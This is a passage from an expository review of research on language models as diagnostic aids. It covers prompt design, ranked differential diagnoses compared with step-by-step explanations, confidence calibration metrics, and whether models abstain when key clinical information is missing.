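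The checker makes mistakes too. Some open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, marked only about 20% of the claims as unsupported. A model may also be unreliable when checking its own answers. Watanabe and colleagues had each model assess its previous responses in a separate session, and keeping only those it judged correct did not improve the results on undecidable cases. Barone and colleagues caution that asking the same model to reconsider does not provide an independent second opinion. A different model would be a better choice, although two models trained on similar text may make the same errors.

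### Published prompts

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompts for AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work in the background at Penda Health. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o and used a separate system prompt for each of five stages: vital signs, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment. Each prompt required the model to give exactly one colour for severity, one reason and one recommended action.

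Much of the prompt text specifies which omissions matter. The prompt for clinical notes requires neck stiffness to be recorded when a patient has a severe headache with fever, but not for every headache. It tells the model not to penalise missing laboratory results, because at that stage the tests have usually not been done yet. It also gives "no fever" noted beside a temperature of 40 °C as an example of a serious contradiction. The treatment prompt clarifies that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin antibiotic.

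AI Consult's diagnosis prompt has the model compare the diagnosis the clinician entered with the notes instead of listing hypotheses, so the model's role is narrower than in the dog case. The table compares AI Consult with the prompt that Kartáč and colleagues used to generate veterinary answers and with the output that Barone and colleagues propose, which nobody has yet validated.

| Clause | Korom and colleagues | Kartáč and colleagues | Barone and colleagues |
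|---|---|---|---|
| Role and reader | Decision support for clinical officers in Nairobi | "Veterinary medicine expert"; no reader named | Define the decision and what the model may contribute |
| Hypotheses, for and against | No; checks the clinician's diagnosis | No; answers the question directly | No list required; recommendations kept apart from facts |
| Source for each statement | No | Yes, with an excerpt and line numbers | Yes, a passage or data field |
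| Data gaps | Yes, with examples of their severity | No | Yes, including missing inputs to risk estimates |
| Contradictions | Yes | No | Yes, inconsistent inputs |
| Rule for declining | No; always returns a colour | Only for numbers absent from the sources | When evidence comparing treatments is lacking |
| Fixed format | Yes, machine-readable | Yes, for citations and an opening summary | Not specified |

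None of the three combines all seven clauses. The veterinary prompt is written for questions about the literature, so its citations refer to journal articles and not to an animal's record. It comes closest to clause 3 and is stricter in one respect, since it forbids any clinical number not found in the sources. But it also asks for a comprehensive, "clinically actionable" response, which could lead a model to give an answer even when the sources offer little support for one.

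### What the clauses cost

The constrained answer about the dog is roughly eight times as long as the unconstrained one. A vet with ten minutes per patient may read only the conclusion, and the entry numbers are then no safeguard. Barone and colleagues concede that a duty to verify every sentence may be unworkable in a busy service. Generating longer output and running a second model also take time. Korom and colleagues report that Penda valued a fast response above the better performance of slower reasoning models, because advice had to arrive before the clinician moved on.

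A prompt can also lead the model to add stock caveats, such as "clinical correlation is advised", that would fit any patient. Instructions to express uncertainty encourage them, and the way researchers score answers can too. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* gives credit to an open answer that appropriately acknowledges missing information, expresses appropriate uncertainty or asks a clarifying question, and a lenient grader might accept a stock phrase. The prompt's clause on data gaps can have the same effect, particularly if software rejects an empty field, because the model must then name a gap even when the record is complete. Letting it write "none", with a reason, would reduce that pressure.

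In early testing at Penda, real omissions from patients' histories set off too many of the most serious alerts. Acting on every omission would have required too great a change in how the clinics recorded histories, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold and used worked examples in the prompt to show the model which omissions justified interrupting the clinician.

A prompt's instructions can also contradict each other. AI Consult's published prompt for vital signs lists a breathing complaint without a recorded respiratory rate or oxygen level under yellow, the middle level of concern. A later line and a worked example both assign the same omission to red. Korom and colleagues do not discuss this contradiction, and the clinical officers could not have known which line produced the colour on their screens.

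The dog prompt has similar faults. Clause 2 forbids a final diagnosis, while clause 6 tells the model to answer any question that can be answered from the record. If a thirsty dog has very high glucose in both blood and urine, the record is enough to diagnose diabetes, and the model can't obey both clauses. Clause 3 requires an entry number after every statement about the patient, but a missing urine test has no entry, so software that strictly enforced the clause would reject the most useful sentences in the list of gaps. The developer could let the model name a single hypothesis when the record excludes the others, and let it write "no entry" after a gap. The software would then have to search the record for a urine test to confirm that there was none.

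## Does a list of possible diagnoses help more than a single answer?

The main reason to ask for several hypotheses, as the dog prompt does, is to prevent early fixation on one diagnosis. A list is also more likely to contain the right answer. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* tested three models from 2024 on 324 radiology quiz cases. Claude 3 Opus put the right diagnosis first in 54% of cases and among its top three in 62%. The corresponding figures were 41% and 49% for GPT-4o, and 34% and 41% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The second and third diagnoses therefore supplied the right answer in roughly one case in thirteen, and in the rest they gave the reader more text and more chances to make a mistake.

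### Evidence without a recommendation

The first item on a ranked list works much like a recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that machines should make no recommendation for some decisions. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an opinion, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, although Miller thinks most decision-support software works like Bluster.

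Miller calls his design "evaluative AI": the software supplies evidence instead of a recommendation. He argues that people who trust a single recommendation look only for evidence that supports it, while people who distrust it get no other help from the software. With his design, they have no recommendation to follow or reject.

Miller's example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It covers seven categories and highlights the three most likely without choosing between them. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. She sees that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine the other two in the same way. Miller suspects that showing probabilities would bring back the fixation on one diagnosis, because readers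 would settle on the highest number.

He also describes a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it. If the same is true of other doctors, showing them more diagnoses won't help much unless the list also gives the evidence against its first item.

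Miller concedes that people who ignore a machine's explanations may ignore its evidence too, and that weighing evidence is more work than accepting an answer. He reserves the design for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, made by someone with time to explore, which would rule out many ten-minute consultations.

### Tests of evaluative AI

Two experiments with members of the public gave conflicting results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their software scored each fact about the house by its "weight of evidence" for a hypothesis:

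weight of evidence = log [ P(finding, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(finding, if it is false) ]

Suppose 60% of patients with pneumonia have a certain finding, compared with 20% of patients with the other diagnoses under consideration. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, 1.1, is the finding's weight in favour of pneumonia. A second finding occurs in 10% of the pneumonia patients and 70% of the others, so its weight is −1.9. If the two findings occur independently, their weights sum to −0.8, and together the findings count against pneumonia.

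Some participants saw the weights for all three price ranges and no recommendation. They judged more accurately than participants who saw the software's prediction with the evidence for it. Their answers matched its wrong predictions less often, but also differed from its correct predictions slightly more often.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked people to estimate how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, and paid them for accuracy. Participants who could view evidence for and against did not do significantly better, and they engaged with it only superficially. They had 20 facts to weigh about each stranger, compared with six about each house in the other experiment, and they had to click to see the evidence. Either difference might explain why the results differed.

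The closest test with clinicians used image software instead of a language model. In *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), 16 spine surgeons and radiologists looked for vertebral fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. They first decided alone, then saw maps of the image areas that supported each of two opposing diagnoses and decided again. Cabitza and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose by 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1. Experienced participants improved significantly on complex cases, while less experienced ones benefited less, possibly because they had too much to take in. Part of the gain could also have come from looking at the same X-ray twice.

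These results apply only loosely to language models, because a model that lists itchiness as evidence against a diagnosis has not calculated a weight from how often itching occurs in each disease.

### The radiology experiment

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a list of possible diagnoses with other kinds of language-model advice. Between 21 November and 1 December 2025, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 cases, making 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from the journal's options.

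The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without a model. Each of the other three read GPT-4's responses to a different prompt, which told it to diagnose the patient, to list and explain several diagnoses, or to diagnose the patient and explain step by step. The list gave five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the responses. They used a version from February 2024, which was already old when the radiologists saw its output.

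| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4 correct | Gain over no advice, in percentage points (95% interval) | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – |
| Single answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% first, 80% anywhere on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% (first diagnosis) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

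Only the step-by-step explanation produced a statistically significant gain over no advice. Radiologists who read it scored 9.7 points higher (3.2 to 16.3) than those who read the list and 7.2 points higher (0.3 to 14.2) than those who read the single answer.

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was sound. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own 63% of the time if the explanation was sound and 80% of the time if the explanation was wrong too. When GPT-4 was right, radiologists followed its first diagnosis less often with the list (75–88% of the time) than with the step-by-step explanation (91–94%). On these figures, the list made fixation worse, although doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid it.

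### How far to trust the result

The figures for wrong advice come from very few cases. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the single answer and four with the step-by-step explanation. The groups therefore faced different sets of mistakes, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others. Spitzer and colleagues also count radiologists as following the advice whenever their diagnosis matches GPT-4's, even if they would have made the same mistake unaided.

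The step-by-step explanation itself was also right 15 percentage points more often than the first diagnosis on the list. That gap is larger than the 9.7 points between the radiologists who read the explanation and those who read the list. The paper's example is a 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye. She had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and tumours in her liver. The step-by-step explanation named melanoma, but the list of five diagnoses did not include it. Her case is therefore more a comparison of a right answer with a wrong one than of two formats.

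GPT-4 scored higher with the step-by-step prompt, but the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the prompts. The higher score may have been due to chance, and the list prompt could score higher in another run.

Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, the list no longer had a disadvantage. The radiologists' accuracy was 77.6% without advice, 89.6% with the single answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the step-by-step explanation. But accuracy this high suggests that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of these cases, so they provide little evidence about how radiologists respond when it is wrong.

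However, after a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice, readers of the step-by-step explanation still had about 2.8 times the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with readers of the list. The researchers generally count a list as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on it. If they did so here, the adjustment treated a list with the right diagnosis in second place as equal to a text that argued only for the right diagnosis, which would make the list look worse than it was.

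The results also change with other adjustments. When the researchers adjusted for experience, computer skills and similar traits, the step-by-step group's lead over the list group shrank to 3.9 points (interval −3.9 to 11.7). When they instead adjusted for decision time and text length, the list group did 4.8 points worse than radiologists without advice. That estimate is hard to interpret because the format of the advice affects how long people take to read it.

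The advantage of step-by-step explanations over lists is thus uncertain. There is stronger evidence that this list was not measurably more helpful than having no model, even though it contained the right diagnosis in 80% of cases.

Explanations do not reliably help doctors either. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians diagnosed skin lesions. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with an AI prediction alone and by 17.7% when a language model's explanation accompanied it, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

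### The illusion of a complete list

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list misled radiologists because it looked complete. They cite research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the possible causes of a failure, such as a car that won't start. People reading these diagrams tend to overlook causes left out of them. Similarly, a radiologist who sees five named diagnoses may choose among them without asking what is missing. Spitzer and colleagues expect a list of five to look more complete than a shorter one. A reader given a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis is not led to think that anyone has considered the alternatives, so if she finds a weak step, she has to think of some herself.

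The experiment did not test this idea, because no group saw a shorter list. An illusion that nothing is missing also can't explain all the errors. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the second was correct, so a radiologist who chose the first passed over a correct answer that was on the list.

The ranking of the diagnoses might affect whether a list helps. GPT-4's list for the woman with melanoma labelled metastatic carcinoma "Best Fit" and gave only findings that supported it, but included a reason against each of the other four diagnoses. Miller objects to ordinary machine explanations because they support the recommended answer and refute the rest. This list does the same, so the experiment tested something closer to a recommendation with four rejected alternatives than to evaluative AI.

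### How good are the lists?

Models seem worse at listing possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) than at naming the final one. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. According to HealthDay (2026), every model failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis, but fewer than 40% of those on the final diagnosis.

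The 80% figure sounds worse than it is because a model failed a question unless it named every correct option and no incorrect one. If the answer key contained six diagnoses, a model that named only five of them failed. The paper's overall accuracy figures are much higher, between 81% and 90% for all the models, apparently because they give partial credit. On that measure, compared with choosing tests, models scored 8 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis and 13 points higher on final diagnosis, so the gap between the two kinds of diagnosis was about 21 points. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, says that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information.

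Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The failure rates cannot show this, because a list fails whether it is too long or too short. The models also had to give the differential at the start of a case, when they had the least information, and no physicians answered the same questions for comparison. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the newer models' scores.

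In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internal medicine physicians preferred differentials written by an AI system called CaBot to those of the doctors who had discussed the same cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Across 22 cases, they rated CaBot's text higher for overall quality, justification of each diagnosis, citations and engaging learners. They were not told which text was which, and identified the source correctly only 26% of the time.

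The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The journal's cases include the results of most investigations, whereas the MSD vignettes require a differential before the test results arrive. A well-argued answer can also be rated highly even if it omits the right diagnosis. Clinicians mainly need to know how often a list includes the right diagnosis and any dangerous alternative, which neither the ratings nor the all-or-nothing scores measure.

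### Features worth keeping

The evidence weakly favours short lists. In the radiology experiment, the third, fourth and fifth diagnoses were never right, so a list of two would have contained as many right answers as the list of five. But the experiment tested one model on 20 cases, and a diagnosis can be worth listing because missing it would be disastrous. A developer could limit the list to two or three likely conditions and add another only if it is dangerous and the findings do not exclude it.

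There is better evidence for considering findings against the first diagnosis than for only listing alternatives. The trainee anaesthetists who looked for such findings made the best decisions, and people judging house prices did better when they saw the evidence on every option. None of these studies gave clinicians two versions of a language model's list that differed only in whether it included findings against the first diagnosis, and none involved veterinarians.

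It is also unclear whether the list should be ranked by likelihood. An unranked list might stop radiologists from just taking the top item, but it would omit useful information, since GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 13 of the 20 cases and its second in only three. A doctor with no time to investigate every possibility needs to know where to start. The developer could instead order the diagnoses by how urgently each needs to be ruled out, which would give the doctor a starting point without implying that the first is the most likely.

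The best time to show the list is also uncertain. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Le and colleagues, however, write that people who see a machine's answer first tend to stick to it even when it is wrong. Making them decide first reduces that error, but experts who have already decided are less likely to use good advice.

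The most direct remedy for the illusion of completeness is to end the list with an explicit "none of these", which the radiology experiment did not include. Readers could easily start to skip the line as a stock phrase. A more specific version would name any finding that the listed diagnoses don't explain. For the woman with melanoma, none of the five justifications mentioned that she had been blind in the affected eye for years, but the step-by-step explanation did, as a sign that the disease had probably begun in the eye.

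## Does the model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

Clinicians could use a percentage beside each hypothesis to judge how far to rely on it, if the model were well calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Checking it takes many cases, because a single diagnosis is either right or wrong and can't show whether the percentage was accurate.

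Suppose a model gives ten diagnoses, each at 90%, and seven are right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. The Brier score measures the error answer by answer. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.25

Lower scores are better, and a model that always stated 50% would also score 0.25. If the model had stated 70% for all ten diagnoses, its confidence would have matched its accuracy and it would have scored 0.21.

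But if a model states 70% confidence for all ten diagnoses, a vet can't tell which three are wrong. A model that stated 90% for the seven right diagnoses and 30% for the three wrong ones would be much more useful, and would have a Brier score of 0.034. This ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

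Many medical studies report the expected calibration error instead. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For the three imaginary models it is 20, 0 and 16 points, so the model that said 70% every time scores best. The measure also ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 had almost the same Brier score (0.104 and 0.109), but their calibration errors were 25 and 8 points. Claude gave high confidence to 88 of its 200 answers and Gemini to 128, so Claude's larger error may reflect too little confidence.

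### Ways to obtain a confidence statement

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it as a percentage or a word. This works with any model and adds one line to the prompt. However, the model generates the number as it generates any other text, and it may barely change from case to case. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of children's wrist X-rays.

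Software can also submit the same case to the model repeatedly and use the share of matching answers as the confidence score. If 14 of 20 answers name Cushing's disease, the confidence in that diagnosis is 70%. The developer pays for 20 answers instead of one and needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded diagnoses are the same. Measuring agreement also can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. Barone and colleagues caution that repeated sampling may identify stable answers but does not guarantee that they are true.

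A third source is the probability the model calculates for each token. In a multiple-choice test, software can read the probability of the letter "B" directly. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared these probabilities with stated confidence on US licensing examination questions. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.87 with token probabilities and 0.68 with stated confidence, and token probabilities did better for every model tested. But developers need access to them, and OpenAI does not release them for its reasoning models, according to *Knowing When to Abstain*. They are also harder to interpret in free text, where the probability of one diagnosis can be split between two names, such as "Cushing's disease" and "hyperadrenocorticism".

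Giving the case to several different models and counting how many give each diagnosis avoids relying on one model's biases. This requires access to all of them, and possibly sending the patient record to several companies. Models trained on much the same text can still give the same wrong answer.

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers with a stated coverage rate, such as 90%. The developer starts with cases whose diagnoses are known, say 100 dogs, and uses software to record the probability the model gave to each dog's correct diagnosis. Suppose that probability was at least 8% for 91 of the dogs. For a new dog, the software then keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%. If the model gives 55% to an effect of prednisolone, 30% to Cushing's disease, 10% to kidney disease and 5% to diabetes, the set contains the first three. Over many dogs, such sets should contain the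 correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

This guarantee holds only if the new patients resemble the earlier ones, so a threshold set on dogs at a referral hospital may fail in a village practice. The coverage rate is also an average, so it could be 97% for common diseases and 40% for rare ones. A set of eight diagnoses can meet the 90% target and still be too large to be useful. *Knowing When to Abstain* used the method on multiple-choice questions, reserving 30% of them to set the threshold, and found that larger sets were associated with lower accuracy. Set size can therefore serve as a warning, but the method needs a probability for every option on a fixed list, which a model writing a free-text answer does not provide.

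### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they used a second prompt to ask the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error, in percentage points |
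|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only fifth in calibration. The average calibration error varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for skin disease to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right half the time has an error of 10 points without ever stating high confidence, so an error of that size does not mean that at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong, contrary to what Boie and colleagues write.

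Results are less reassuring on harder cases. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, ran 94 quiz cases 20 times each through four models. They compared the confidence stated alongside the first answer, the share of repeats that gave the most common answer, and a score that multiplies that share by the answer's average stated confidence. An answer given in 12 of 20 repeats with an average stated confidence of 80% scores 48. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones.

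| Model | First answer correct | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Han and colleagues favour the combined score, the only measure that was statistically significant in all four models. But with 94 cases, most of the confidence intervals are about 0.2 wide, and for Claude, asking once did at least as well as asking 20 times. The clearest gain is for Gemini 3 Pro, whose first stated confidence was almost useless. A developer would have to test the measures on the model in use.

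The study of the most recent model used real patients but tested prognosis, not diagnosis. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, gave GPT-5.5 Thinking the records of 216 people who had bled from a burst artery in the brain. In May 2026 they asked it for the probability that each patient would later develop a shortage of blood to the brain, and for its confidence in that estimate. Its average confidence was about 74% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong. Roughly a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75% or more were wrong.

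Ay and colleagues conclude that the confidence score is unreliable. However, an error rate of one quarter is about what a stated confidence of 75% should mean, so the main fault may be poor discrimination rather than overconfidence. The model's predicted probability of the complication was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75, close to the 0.71 to 0.76 of two intensive care specialists. It was also more stable. When the researchers repeated the cases of 20 patients in new chats, the probability changed by 3.9 points on average, whereas the confidence score was only moderately reproducible. These results favour asking the model how probable a disease is over asking how sure it is of its answer.

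Even so, the probabilities added only a little information. Their Brier score was between 0.183 and 0.189. About 30% of the patients with a clear outcome had the complication, and stating 30% for each would have scored 0.21.

Results for a whole differential diagnosis are mixed. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) scored how models distributed probability over four diagnoses. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but several models gave substantial probability to clinically unacceptable diagnoses, sometimes when the same list included a plausible one.

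### How far should a new finding shift the judgement?

Confidence also has to change by the right amount when a result arrives. Medical schools test this with script concordance questions. For example, a breathless patient may have a clot in her lungs, and her chest X-ray comes back normal. The candidate rates how that changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. A panel of experts answers the same question, and the candidate earns more credit the more experts chose the same answer. In the usual scoring, if six of ten experts choose 0, three choose −1 and one chooses −2, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

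McCoy and colleagues (2025) collected 750 such questions from ten datasets and compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully trained physicians. PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The reasoning models matched or exceeded students on several of the examinations but did not perform as well as senior residents or fully trained physicians.

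*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. In a real consultation, a model like this could rank a rare disease too highly because of one slightly raised enzyme.

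PCMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. The scores only partly support this. In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, but the later o3, also a reasoning model, did better than both. Models are scored on agreement with a panel rather than with what was eventually found in a patient, so a model that made a large and correct shift could lose points. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) include the public questions in *Medmarks*, a free collection of tests, so developers can check newer models.

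### Words, numbers and disclaimers

Clause 6 of the dog prompt asks the model to say when the record does not settle the diagnosis, but not to give a percentage. Words such as "likely" avoid false precision, but one vet may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%, and the same vet may read it differently for a cold than for a cancer. A developer must decide what percentage a word stands for before measuring its calibration.

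Clinicians can also misread numerical probabilities, because they interpret them against their own idea of how common a disease is. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul estimated the probability of disease in short case descriptions. Their median estimate before any test was 10% for breast cancer, where the evidence supported 0.2%, and 5% for colorectal cancer, where it supported 0.06%. A doctor with those expectations might be reassured by a well-calibrated estimate of 2% for breast cancer, although that would be ten times the usual risk. A tool could print the usual risk beside its estimate, or define its words on screen, for example "likely (60–80%)".

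A general disclaimer is less informative than either. "AI can make mistakes" appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart and has an AUROC of 0.5. A statement about a specific claim can vary from claim to claim. From "Cushing's disease is uncertain because the dog may still be taking prednisolone (entry 2)", the vet learns which hypothesis to doubt, why, and what to ask the owner. She can also check the reason against the record, which she cannot do with a bare 55%. The reason may still be wrong, and a percentage is not better calibrated just because it is attached to a specific claim.

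### Do newer models and better prompts help?

Newer models appear better calibrated on examination questions. In the study by Boie and colleagues, GPT-5's calibration error was half that of GPT-4o, and the full GPT-5 did better than its two smaller versions. Some of this improvement can come from higher accuracy alone, without better judgement of uncertainty. A model that always states 95% confidence becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, even though its stated confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers.

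The gap can return on harder cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error of 6 points on the examination questions. On the ultrasound cases, where it got about half the diagnoses right, the error was 19 points even with the best measure Han and colleagues tried. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate of eight models, but its stated confidence did not correlate significantly with its accuracy.

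There is less evidence that changing the wording of a prompt helps. The general warnings that Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested barely lowered stated confidence. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to how often models declined to answer. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tried to improve stated confidence by changing the models themselves, using two small models and questions about medical images. Their stated confidence still did not distinguish right from wrong answers when a question needed several steps of clinical reasoning.

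A developer can correct some overconfidence without changing the model or the prompt. If a model's answers at 90% confidence have been right 70% of the time in comparable patients, the software can display 70% instead. For the ten diagnoses at the start of this section, that lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. The developer needs cases with confirmed diagnoses to make the correction, and must repeat it when the model or the patients change. The correction also doesn't change how the answers rank, so the vet still cannot tell which three of the ten are wrong.

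## Does the model notice missing information and hold back?

When a record lacks something important, a diagnostic assistant can answer anyway, ask for the missing item, or abstain, which means declining to answer because the information is insufficient. For the dog that may still be taking prednisolone, it could diagnose Cushing's disease, ask whether the owner has given any tablets since 20 February, or say that the record is not enough to settle the diagnosis. The researcher Maximin Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a thoughtful clinician would ask for more information. The models his group tested instead gave fluent recommendations, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case.

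### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a model that is allowed to abstain. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, had the model Qwen 3.8 27B either name a diagnosis or abstain in 200 test cases, most of them incomplete. It gave 105 right diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times:

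coverage = (105 + 32) ÷ 200 = 68.5%

selective risk = 32 ÷ (105 + 32) = 23.4%

Selective risk and coverage mean little separately. A model that answers only one easy case out of 200 and gets it right has a selective risk of zero. Multiplying the two numbers gives the share of all cases that end in a wrong diagnosis, which is 16% here.

Abstention lowers selective risk only if the model tends to decline the cases it would have got wrong. Software can try to achieve this by withholding answers below a confidence threshold. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for seven right diagnoses and 30% for three wrong ones, a 50% threshold gives 70% coverage and no errors. If its stated confidence is 70% for all ten, any threshold either withholds every answer or lets all three errors through, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

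### Removing the deciding fact

The most direct test is to delete something the diagnosis depends on. *Knowing When to Abstain*, published in January 2026, does this with 1,007 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 1,000 from Amboss. For each question, GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts, chose the one whose removal would most hinder a correct answer, and rewrote the question without it. A question about pericarditis, for example, might lose the sentence about the pain easing when the patient leans forward. The answer options stayed the same, except that one version added an option to abstain.

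Removing a fact doesn't always make a question undecidable, so human annotators checked a sample of 49 altered questions. They judged that a clinician should hold back on 38 of them. The models in this part of the study, all from the Qwen family, abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11. They therefore flagged 13% of the undecidable questions (recall), and 71% of their abstentions were justified (precision).

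Because 78% of the sample was undecidable, about 78% of a model's abstentions would have been correct even if it abstained at random. The precision therefore doesn't by itself support the researchers' interpretation that the model rarely abstains without need. The Qwen models abstained on 13% of the undecidable questions and 18% of the decidable ones. Their seven abstentions are too few to show that they did worse than chance, but give no sign that they abstained because a fact was missing.

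The prompt may explain part of this. It told the models that only one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it, which is nearly the opposite of asking them to report when the record is insufficient for a diagnosis. The models in the study are also fairly old; the best known are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Across the full set of questions, adding an option to abstain raised the models' measured uncertainty far more than deleting the key fact did. The researchers conclude that developers should offer the option. But the result also means that the measure responded more to the question's format than to the missing information about the patient. Some of the rise may be automatic, because the researchers measured uncertainty by how many options remained plausible, and adding an option can increase that number.

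### Removing the right answer

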